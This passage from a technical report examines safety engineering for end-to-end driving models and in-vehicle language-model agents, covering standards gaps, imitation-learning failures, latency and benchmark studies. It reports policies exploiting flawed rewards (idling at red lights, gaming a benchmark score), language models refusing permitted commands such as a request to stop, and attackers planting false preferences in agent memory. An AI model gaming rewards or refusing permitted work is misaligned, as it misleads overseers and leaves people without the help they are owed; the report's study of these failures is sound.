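Pitale and colleagues then added safeguards, including a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty and an evaluator that checks planned paths against rules and physics. Both scores of 252 fell to 63 because the detection score dropped from 4 to 1, while severity and occurrence stayed the same. For every failure in their table, only the detection score changed. The scores are expert judgements, and the paper contains no experiment in which the monitor caught a phantom pedestrian or a missed one.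 The lower scores are therefore estimates of the risk if the safeguards worked almost perfectly.

The analysis gives engineers a better list of failures to look for than treating the model as a single box would. But it requires access to the model's architecture, which a carmaker buying a model from a supplier might not have. The stages it examines are also steps in a computation, and no one has written a requirement for what the denoiser must do about pedestrians. An analyst can therefore identify the denoiser as a possible cause of a failure but has no requirement to test it against.

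### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The car industry has its own guidance for AI in safety-related functions, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover cases where their performance falls short. Engineers still analyse hazards under the vehicle-level standards, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once they have assigned a safety requirement to an AI system.

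*Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, by General Motors researcher Ramesh, describes separate safety life cycles for the AI component and its datasets, both tied to the life cycle of the wider system. Developers derive AI safety requirements, then derive data requirements from those. They test the system, analyse the causes of its errors and keep monitoring it after release. If they modify the model, they must approve it again before it returns to the road.

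Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the first step with their motorway detector. They derived nine specific requirements from a general requirement to use diverse sensors. The detector must classify its location correctly at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80. They offer the list as a proof of concept, and it needs some work. The detector must produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, the 99% requirement would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the other permits one.

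Such requirements are easier to write for a component that answers one question with a known right answer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component, and finds that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems.

Using one end-to-end model seems to simplify the conversion, because nearly the whole target falls on one component, but it can greatly increase the testing needed. Suppose the car is allowed to fail to stop in at most one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian behind a van. A modular design could use two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent and the rest of the system works, both will miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, encounters. About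 300 trials without a miss would support each detector's figure with 95% confidence. Testing the end-to-end model directly to the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The modular design's smaller number of trials depends on the detectors' misses being independent, which requires separate evidence.

Data requirements are easier to apply to an end-to-end model, because its training data largely takes the place of a specification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives guidelines for end-to-end driving datasets and discusses properties from ISO/PAS 8800 such as completeness and independence. In the pedestrian example, completeness would require recordings with vans of different heights, adults and children, darkness and rain. Independence would mean keeping the test recordings separate from the training data.

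Even with a complete set of recordings, the right response can remain unclear. Detector training data can be labelled to show that a pedestrian is present, but the only label for an imitation-trained driving model is what the human driver did. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's actions help generate the experience it learns from. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the specification's data work as applying to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, but do not list reinforcement learning.

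Two annexes to the specification cover the problem of missing parts, one on gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and the other on identifying software units within neural networks. Both are informative, meaning they offer guidance but impose no requirements. ISO's August 2024 draft also covers interpretable internal features and differences between "teacher" and "student" models, which matters for designs like Waymo's. However, ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

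ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on helping each project build its own argument. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that, as a result, developers know what they must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it in practice. Monitoring and re-approval after release apply fully to an end-to-end model. They are also more burdensome for such a model, because a small retraining can affect any of its behaviour and engineers have no component boundaries that would justify running fewer tests.

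### The parts that remain conventional

A car with an end-to-end model still contains much ordinary hardware and software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, recommends deciding at the start which parts ISO 26262 still covers. A conventional program that prepares data for an AI model stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system.

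The same division applies to driving. Engineers can verify the brakes, the power supply and the software that executes the network. They can use a checksum to detect corrupted weights, an error-detecting code to protect the speed signal and a timer to trigger a fallback if the model's output arrives late. Some methods also carry over to the model itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats its statistical methods as largely independent of the technology, but calls for extra care with problems such as overfitting to the training examples.

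ISO 26262 still applies to much of the engineering in a car that uses a neural network. A faulty camera connection, for example, could easily cause the car to miss a pedestrian. But even a car that follows the standard can run the approved weights on time, with sound inputs, and still fail to brake when it should.

### New editions of the standards

Revisions are under way, but the rules for software have not yet changed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software development, remains current after a 2024 review. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety certification company UL, lists AI among the subjects the third edition needs to cover and gives 2027 as the earliest expected publication date.

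The parts are at different stages of drafting. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which covers vocabulary, was still a working draft when comments closed on 3 March 2026. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* has reached a 12-week ballot.

The second edition of the SOTIF standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an earlier stage. It entered ISO's work programme as a new project on 14 October 2025. ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and Ramesh reports that the planners are considering whether to include systems based on language models.

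The new edition of ISO 26262 seems unlikely to cover a driving model that runs exactly as trained but fails to stop for a pedestrian. The Part 8 draft excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems from its scope, so this kind of failure would remain a matter for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

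## How learned driving policies fail

A driving model can run exactly as trained and still make the car do the wrong thing. Because no part is broken, engineers have to work out what the model learned and why. Researchers call such a model a policy, a general term for anything that turns observations into actions. Much of what they know about how driving policies fail comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which they can restage a dangerous scene and change one detail at a time.

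### Compounding error

A model trained only on recordings of good driving can drift because each small steering error gives it a view that the recordings rarely include, which makes the next error more likely.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result:

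J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected cost of a whole drive under the learned policy, J(π*) is the expert's cost, and T is the number of decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the model departs from the expert's action in situations the expert encounters. T is squared because the model has T chances to make a first mistake and may then get every remaining decision wrong. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach T²ε = 100² × 0.0001 = 1. If each mistake affected only one decision, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.01.

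Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy that acts 20 times a second, so a hundred decisions cover only five seconds of driving, and one minute contains 1,200. Over that minute, at the same error rate, the two figures become 144 and 0.12.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Then the model drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, including those that follow from its own mistakes. Engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain and repeat. If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it brings about itself, the bound becomes:

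J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, and u = 1 gives the figure of 0.01 above. If one wrong action puts the car in the path of a truck, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is still in use. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes steering networks trained with it in CARLA, with a conventional path-following program as the expert. The DAgger rounds continued after the large "teacher" network could already stay in its lane, and the small "student" network trained from it came 2.7 times closer to the desired driving. The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's bad positions. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but nobody would put a human driver into those positions on a public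 road.

The T² bound describes the worst case, and plain imitation can do much better. Kieto used 3.3 hours of simulated driving without DAgger, and reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision. This was an informal observation on empty roads, not a controlled measurement. The recordings also began with the car slightly off-centre or at a slight angle, which may have helped the policy learn to recover. An earlier version, trained on about seven minutes of driving, followed the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten.

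Drift is an old problem in control engineering, and the shifted camera images that Bojarski and colleagues used in 2016 were an early answer to it. A conventional lane-keeping controller uses an equation to set the correction for each distance from the lane centre, so an engineer can check that it brings the car back. A learned policy's correction depends on its training examples, and inspection is unlikely to reveal a faulty one because every output can look good on recorded driving. Kieto's policy differed from the expert's steering by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto points out that such a figure does not show that a policy can drive.

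### Causal confusion

A policy can also match the expert's actions by relying on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that sees both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the recorded driver brakes, so a model can predict braking from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model may not brake for a pedestrian.

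A typical symptom is that extra information makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which other researchers trained two versions of the same network in the video game GTA V, one of which also received the car's recent path.

| Measure (lower is better) | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
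| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The version with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The collision figures have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they are weak evidence on their own. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games and simple control tasks when they added the previous action to a policy's inputs.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe what they call the inertia problem, which affects everyday driving. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary a moment later. A policy that receives its own speed can therefore learn that zero speed means no acceleration, and fail to pull away when the light turns green. They trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed from the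 picture, so that the policy would depend less on the measured speed. They also found that more recordings can make driving worse, because most of the new material repeats the same common behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a related problem, in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action.

Mistaking a correlation for a cause is a familiar error in statistics but a new kind of fault in vehicle control. A programmer is unlikely to write a rule to brake when the brake light is on, and a reviewer would notice it, but a trained network contains no written rules to review. Codevilla and colleagues note that a system with an explicit traffic-light detector avoids the inertia problem in principle. However, such a system can't recover from a missed detection or a cause that its designers left out.

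### Shortcuts in current driving models

More recent work has found shortcuts by altering a policy's inputs and watching its plans. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, did this with a planner that receives exact object positions from CARLA instead of camera images. It performed well on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, with a driving score of 92.4. This score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The altered inputs nevertheless exposed several faults:

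- **Roadworks:** the planner swerved around a construction site even after the researchers had moved it to the opposite lane. When they removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, it planned to drive straight into the sign.
- **Overtaking:** with oncoming traffic in the way, the planned speed jumped once the researchers had turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees. The expert in the recordings turned out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign of a clear road.
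- **Speed limits:** raising the limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to a crossing pedestrian. The planner did not receive its own speed and seems to have inferred it from the limit.

Giving the planner its own speed as an input might have fixed the last fault, but in early trials the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of the extra input. The planner received correct object positions in all of these tests, so testing the perception software alone would not have revealed the faults. Some of the shortcuts may be specific to CARLA, whose scenarios repeat the same few obstacles and timings.

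The expert that the model imitates can also cause confusion. In most CARLA research, the expert is a program that reads the simulator's internal state. It may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, even though the camera recording shows only the van. The model must then learn to brake without seeing the pedestrian, and may associate braking with something else in the image.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested whether a driving model learns better when the expert it imitates relies less on information the model lacks. They changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the model's view, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and depended less on exact knowledge of other vehicles' speeds. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from the new expert. The model's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres,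 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The new expert scored about as well as the old one, so better driving by the expert does not explain the gain. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to human demonstrations.

The same model had learned another shortcut, which was to steer aggressively towards the next navigation point even when traffic or an obstacle was in the way. Changing how the network processed that point raised the score on the longer routes to 40.7, and adding the previous and following points raised it to 42.1.

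Learned driving policies can also still use the car's own motion data as a shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can score competitively from motion and navigation data alone. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded real-world scenes, Nguyen and colleagues list 65.6 for a network without cameras, 83.8 for an established camera-based model and 94.5 for human drivers. On a harder version of the benchmark, the network without cameras scored 12.7 and the camera-based model 23.1.

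Researchers have proposed many remedies for causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly withholding the car's past motion during training, and *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes the scene and the car's motion in separate branches. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each instance of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another instance. The general alternative is DAgger, which is laborious because an expert has to keep answering queries.

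### Rare situations and confident errors

A policy may have no useful training examples of a rare event. Researchers can measure part of this problem by leaving one simulated town out of the training data and testing there. Nguyen and colleagues' best model scored 14.65 when its training included the town and 4.04 when it did not, on a normalised driving score that adjusts for distance. The PlanT planner fell from 28.6 to 13.4 in a similar test, although it received perfect object positions in both cases. Leaving out the town also removed almost 40% of the training data, so the drop reflects less varied training data as well as an unfamiliar place.

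Gerstenecker and colleagues also moved the car progressively closer to a parked vehicle that was about to cut in. The planner slowed down as expected at gaps of six metres or more, but at shorter gaps it planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision. The training data contained no cut-ins that late. It contained no crashes either, and after a collision the planner often kept accelerating and hit something else.

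These are confident errors in the sense that the planner issued a definite command with no indication of uncertainty. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not measure the planner's confidence. Its output was a list of positions to drive through, and a plan for 36 km/h looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar scenes or none. A separate runtime monitor can try to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can also make mistakes.

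Conventional systems also fail in situations nobody anticipated, which is why engineers following ISO 21448 search for unknown hazardous scenarios. But in a conventional system, a programmer can write a default for such situations, such as braking for anything within six metres, and a reviewer can check that it is there. A learned policy's default comes from its training, and this planner's default was to drive normally.

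Checking individual components may not reveal a danger that depends on what a scene means. Ullrich and colleagues compare a street outside a school, where children may step out between vehicles, with a highway with a traffic jam in one lane. A free-space detector could correctly report a similar clear area in both, but the car should drive more slowly past the school.

The usual remedy is broader training data, which helps with conditions that somebody thought to include. Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network only in clear conditions, and it failed in some conditions missing from its training data. They trained another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun until it stayed in its lane.

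### Exploitation of a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning depends less on recorded examples, but it depends heavily on how the reward is defined. Training favours any behaviour that raises the total reward, including behaviour the designers did not want.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions for driving. In seven of them, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked. For example, if a policy earns one point for each percent of the route and loses 10 points for a collision, a crash halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40, while a parked car scores 0.

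A larger crash penalty can correct the order and still allow far too many crashes. With a penalty of 150, the crash scores −100 and a completed trip scores 100, so a policy that crashes on just under half its trips would still score better than a parked car. Moving the break-even point to one crash in a million trips would require a penalty of about 100 million points. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it. If the penalty is very high, however, a policy that still drives badly may learn not to drive at all.

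Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that some policies trained with a popular reward learned to exploit it. The reward adds points for the right speed, position and direction. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns points there. Because CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, some policies learned to stay put through the green and collect more points at the next red. Many later lost this habit, but the finished policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a similar loophole in simulated traffic, where an early version of the model increased its speed reward by making most vehicles stall.

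Jaeger and colleagues replaced the added points with a simpler reward:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − C

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that time step. Each factor p is 1, or lower if the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit. C is a penalty for a collision or running a red light, either of which also ends the drive. A policy can earn at most 100 points for the whole route, so waiting earns nothing.

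The benefit of the simpler reward depended on the training set-up. With 1,024 samples in each training batch, it led to a driving score of 38, compared with 2 for the old reward. With 256 samples, it led to a score of 21, compared with 34 for the old reward. With far more data and larger batches, the method reached 64.

The loophole can also lie in a benchmark that developers use as a reward. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied the NAVSIM score, whose original version gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They shifted planned paths sideways so that the car travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of its lane. Across 42 matched pairs, the score changed by an average of about 0.00002. They then compared published models before and after reinforcement learning:

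| Model | Benchmark score | Lane keeping | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

Two of the models scored higher on the benchmark but kept to their lanes less well, although Qwen-Drive's small change in direction was not statistically significant. NoRD improved on all three measures. It started from a lower score, which left more room for improvement, and it chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving. A flawed reward can therefore lead to worse driving, but does not always do so.

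Badly chosen targets are an old problem in management, and conventional planners can have them too, because they minimise cost functions that engineers write by hand. Reinforcement learning searches much more widely for ways to score well. Engineers can read the reward function and, before training, compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked. But they cannot tell from it which loophole a policy will find, and no component is faulty when the policy finds one.

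### Retraining that damages other behaviour

Because an end-to-end model's behaviours share weights, retraining that repairs one can damage another. For a small training step aimed at a new behaviour, the change in the error on an old one is approximately:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

L_old and L_new are the errors on the old and new behaviours, η is the step size, and ∇L lists how quickly an error grows as each weight increases. Suppose only two weights matter, with ∇L_new = (3, 1) and ∇L_old = (−2, 1). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives −6 + 1 = −5. With η = 0.01, the step lowers the new error by about 0.1 and raises the old one by about 0.05.

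Nguyen and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they weakened their model's attraction to navigation points. Infractions fell overall, but the car strayed from its route more often. The attraction was a shortcut that had steered the car towards obstacles, but it had also brought the car back to its route after a deviation.

Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen-Drive, although they compared released versions and did not study a repair. They tested versions with and without reinforcement learning in the same 288 simulated scenes, carrying out the plans in two ways. When a standard controller steered a simulated car along each plan, reinforcement learning reduced road departures from 66 to 27. When the simulator instead placed the car exactly at the planned positions, reinforcement learning increased departures from 26 to 111.

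The difference seems to come from repeated replanning. When the researchers made the car follow its first plan to the end, how it carried out that plan hardly affected the score. In an earlier set of runs with exact placement, 83% of the retrained model's plans included slowing down, so a reviewer looking at one plan at a time would usually have seen a car about to slow down. Yet in 196 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. This happened in only one scene with the version before reinforcement learning.

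A policy's behaviour can also change when nobody is trying to fix a fault. Kieto kept training the CARLA policy past the version chosen for release. Soon afterwards, its score for detecting turns dropped to zero and took about a dozen passes through the data to recover. Kieto did not investigate the cause. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on the same data can perform very differently depending on their starting weights and the order of the examples.

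Regressions also occur in conventional software, but an end-to-end model has no component boundaries to limit how much must be retested. There is also less evidence for remedies for regressions than for remedies for the other failures. DAgger keeps old examples in the training data, which should help preserve old behaviour. Ghalan and colleagues trained their mixed-weather networks in rounds, starting each round from the previous weights and using smaller steps, but they did not measure how many regressions this prevented.

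Zhu and colleagues recommend tracking individual behaviours as well as the total score, and repeating tests with a different way of executing the plans. These tests can detect regressions but not prevent them. A developer that repairs its fleet through software updates, as Waymo has done in its recalls, therefore needs to retest behaviour that the update was not meant to change.

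## Language-model agents in vehicles and the hazards they add

A vehicle agent starts from a spoken or written request, whereas the driving policies described so far turn sensor data into motion. The agent can misunderstand the request, pick the wrong function or answer too late, even in a car whose driving model works well. The resulting harm depends on what the agent controls.

### Four roles for an agent

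The agents in cars on sale are mostly cabin assistants. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their voice assistants, and that BMW has announced language-model abilities for its own. In September, auto connected car news (2026) reported that Volvo had updated its XC40 and added Google Gemini. Agents closer to the driving task are still in trials or research.

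| Role | What the agent does | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant | Operates windows, climate, lights, navigation and calls on request | Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen | In production |
| Explainer | Describes why the car is turning or slowing | Wayve's LINGO-2, which also drives | Tested on public roads |
| Adviser on manoeuvres | Suggests a decision or rough path that other software refines | DriveVLM | Research |
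| Source of driving commands | Chooses steering and speed, or picks a stored driving routine | Talk2Drive, DrivingBench | Research |

Waymo's slow path, its vision-language model, resembles an adviser, but it interprets the road scene and not a passenger's goals.

In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) propose a design with two agents and use it to work out where things could go wrong. A personal agent talks to the people in the car, remembers their preferences and consults outside services. If a passenger mentions a six o'clock train, it might record the goal "arrive by 5:45". A separate driving-strategy agent combines that goal with traffic and road conditions and proposes a route, a following distance or a lane change. Fixed rules check the proposal before it reaches the conventional planning software.

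They also rank agents by how much they can do independently:

- **Level 0:** follows fixed rules, such as those behind a standard driver alert
- **Level 1:** interprets the situation and makes recommendations, but cannot plan or use tools by itself
- **Level 2:** carries out a limited task in several steps, with access to some tools
- **Level 3:** draws on long-term context and weighs several goals
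- **Level 4:** negotiates and shares information with other agents
- **Level 5:** sets and revises its own goals across many kinds of task

These levels of agency are independent of SAE's levels of driving automation. A car driven entirely by a person could have a Level 3 agent that rearranges the day's stops, while a driverless taxi could have nothing above Level 0 in the cabin. An assessor needs to know both levels because an agent's mistake matters more when no driver is there to notice it.

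### The Talk2Drive experiment

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested an agent in the riskiest of these roles, as a source of driving commands. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribes the driver's words. A language model receives the transcript and a prompt about the driving scenario, then selects a script, such as one for stopping or changing lanes. Running the script makes the vehicle act.

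The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop in a quiet test set-up, ten each for highway, intersection and parking scenarios. They tested each of four language models this way, with memory turned off so that earlier runs could not affect later ones. They also compared each choice with that of a simple keyword-matching rule.

The distances below show how far a car would travel at 50 km/h during each delay.

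| Model | Mean delay | Distance | Worst delay | Distance | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 25 m | 4.62 s | 64 m | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 43 m | 4.55 s | 63 m | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 51 m | 5.24 s | 73 m | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (language model only) | 243 m | 105.07 s | 1,459 m | 63.3% |

The car in the earlier pedestrian example needed about 22 metres to detect a person and stop. With the fastest model here, it would travel farther than that, on average, before it began to respond. Speech recognition caused most of that model's delay. Its average time ranged from 1.19 to 1.63 seconds across the four runs, so the car would have travelled 17 to 23 metres even if the language model had then decided instantly.

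The agreement figures are hard to interpret because the keyword rule does not reliably give the right answer. For "Please speed up", the rule selected a change to the left lane, which is a doubtful choice, and all four models received credit for selecting it too. A model that disagreed with the rule might have interpreted the driver's request better, or might have selected something dangerous.

The system sometimes acted on badly transcribed commands. In the Claude run, Whisper transcribed "Slow down and move to the right lane" as an empty string, and the system still chose to change to the left lane. In the Gemini run, "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" became "you", and the system chose to stop, which happened to suit the request. A safer design would have asked the driver to repeat the command.

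When the researchers said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fastest of the four models, replied that it could not assist. The other three chose to stop. Refusing can be a sensible default for a chatbot, but in a moving car it leaves the vehicle doing whatever it was already doing.

Feakins and colleagues offer these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of their frequency. The 30 commands were not a random sample of what drivers say. Even if they had been, one refusal in 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

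### Delay with newer models and on real vehicles

Running a smaller model locally avoids the delay of an internet connection. Henel, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, built a voice assistant for the people who supervise an autonomous racing car. They trained Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, to sort requests into 17 classes. It classified 97.63% of its test commands correctly, in an average of 1.39 seconds. Before this training, it classified 27% of an initial set of 85 commands correctly. The best online model on the same set reached 86% but took 21 seconds.

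Those figures somewhat favor the local model. It had a different test from the online models, which received no special training. The researchers also used GPT-4 to paraphrase commands and enlarge the dataset before splitting it into training and test examples, so the test may have contained close variants of training commands. The 1.39 seconds exclude speech recognition and the operator's confirmation of the command. The model ran on a laptop graphics processor, not in the car.

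Moving a model into a vehicle can slow it down. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed five driving models on a full-scale vehicle. One of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, also generates written reasoning of varying length, though none of the five is an agent that takes requests. Alpamayo-1.5's median time rose from 0.96 seconds in the laboratory to 1.34 seconds when it ran alone on the vehicle's computer, which had the same model of graphics processor. It took 2.01 seconds with the cameras, logging and other driving software running, and 4.53 seconds when the researchers also opened the vehicle's display tools. A car at 50 km/h travels 63 metres in 4.53 seconds. An agent that shares a computer with a car's screens could slow down in the same way, so a laboratory measurement is a poor basis for a safety limit.

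More capable general-purpose models do not remove the problem. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four such models controlled a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked with cones in a parking lot. Each model could request a camera image, set the steering and speed, or stop the car. The car kept moving while a command was active, and a person sat with a foot over the brake. GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone on its second attempt, after 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its third attempt, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never passed the first corner.

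The median time between a model's previous tool call and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically moved about 4 metres since the camera took the image used for that command. The speed limit on the course was 3.5 metres per second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

Delay also interfered with the models' attempts to correct themselves. After its second failure, Grok's new plan was to send each command before the previous one ran out, but on the next attempt all of its commands arrived after the car had stopped. The researchers ran only one series of attempts per model, so the ranking may not replicate, but the timing problem appeared in every series.

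### Misread requests

An agent has to interpret a request and decide whether to carry it out. For example, unlocking the doors is reasonable when the car is parked but dangerous at highway speed. Afroze and colleagues tested this decision with 202 written scenarios. Each scenario gave the command, the speaker's role, whether the system had verified the speaker's identity, what the car was doing and which functions were available. The model could carry out the request, refuse, ask for clarification or confirmation, leave the action to the driver, start an emergency response, or report that the car had no such function.

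| Model | Wrongly carried out (of 161) | Wrongly refused (of 41) | Failed to ask for clarification (of 20) | Missed emergencies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (local) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (local) | 22 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two models that ran locally, on a graphics processor with 6 GB of memory, did much worse than the three that ran online. Carmakers therefore have to choose between a model small enough to run in the car, which may make more mistakes, and a larger online model, which depends on the mobile network. Henel and colleagues' results suggest that special training can narrow the gap for a short list of commands.

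A model can also look safe because it refuses to do anything useful. When Afroze and colleagues gave the smallest model only general safety advice, it carried out no forbidden requests but refused all 41 permitted ones. With detailed rules, it refused 17 permitted requests and carried out 6 forbidden ones. A test that counts only forbidden actions would therefore give a better score to the version that refuses everything, including a request to stop.

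The benchmark is easier than real driving because it assumes that the car has transcribed the command perfectly and knows who is speaking. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules they gave the models, so the scores measure how well a model follows those rules, not whether the rules are right.

Ambiguous requests cause trouble even for stronger models. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants in conversations with a simulated user. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies, and some tasks are ambiguous. The assistant should resolve the ambiguity from available information if possible and otherwise ask the user. The best reasoning models passed fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks consistently, often because they acted too soon.

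Consistent success is a demanding standard, and a relevant one for a car. An assistant that completes a task correctly 80% of the time will do so three times in a row in only 51% of cases (0.8³), if its errors are independent. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the assistant will work in daily use.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. While developing DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes said it was ready to drive and then declined, and that its willingness depended on how the prompt and tools described the task. A model might have good reason to decline to control a real car, but engineers can plan for a refusal only if they know when it will happen.

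### Stale and corrupted memory

An agent that remembers preferences can apply one that no longer holds, or that belongs to somebody else. *VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated cars shared by several people. Each car came with a history of more than 80 events, in which people changed their minds, corrected mistakes and disagreed with one another. The agent then had to adjust the car's settings to suit a new request, and passed only if every setting was correct.

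When the researchers supplied the relevant memory directly, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 90.6% of the tasks. It passed 64.8% when it had to rely on its own summary of the history, and 57.4% when it stored preferences as separate entries instead. The best of the specialised memory products reached only 65.8%. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as a seat in the wrong position, but the same weakness could affect a remembered driving preference.

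Suppose a driver who is late for a flight asks the car to keep shorter gaps to the traffic ahead. The personal agent stores this as a general preference. A month later, on a wet road, the driving-strategy agent receives "prefers short gaps" and proposes a short gap. Each step works as designed, and the gap may still be above the minimum the rules allow.

An attacker could achieve the same thing by inserting a false preference into memory. Eslami and Yu point out that the effect could last across many trips and be difficult to trace. Conventional software can often detect a corrupted number because it falls outside its permitted range or fails an error-detecting code, but a false memory can be an ordinary sentence that neither check would catch.

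### Wrong tool calls

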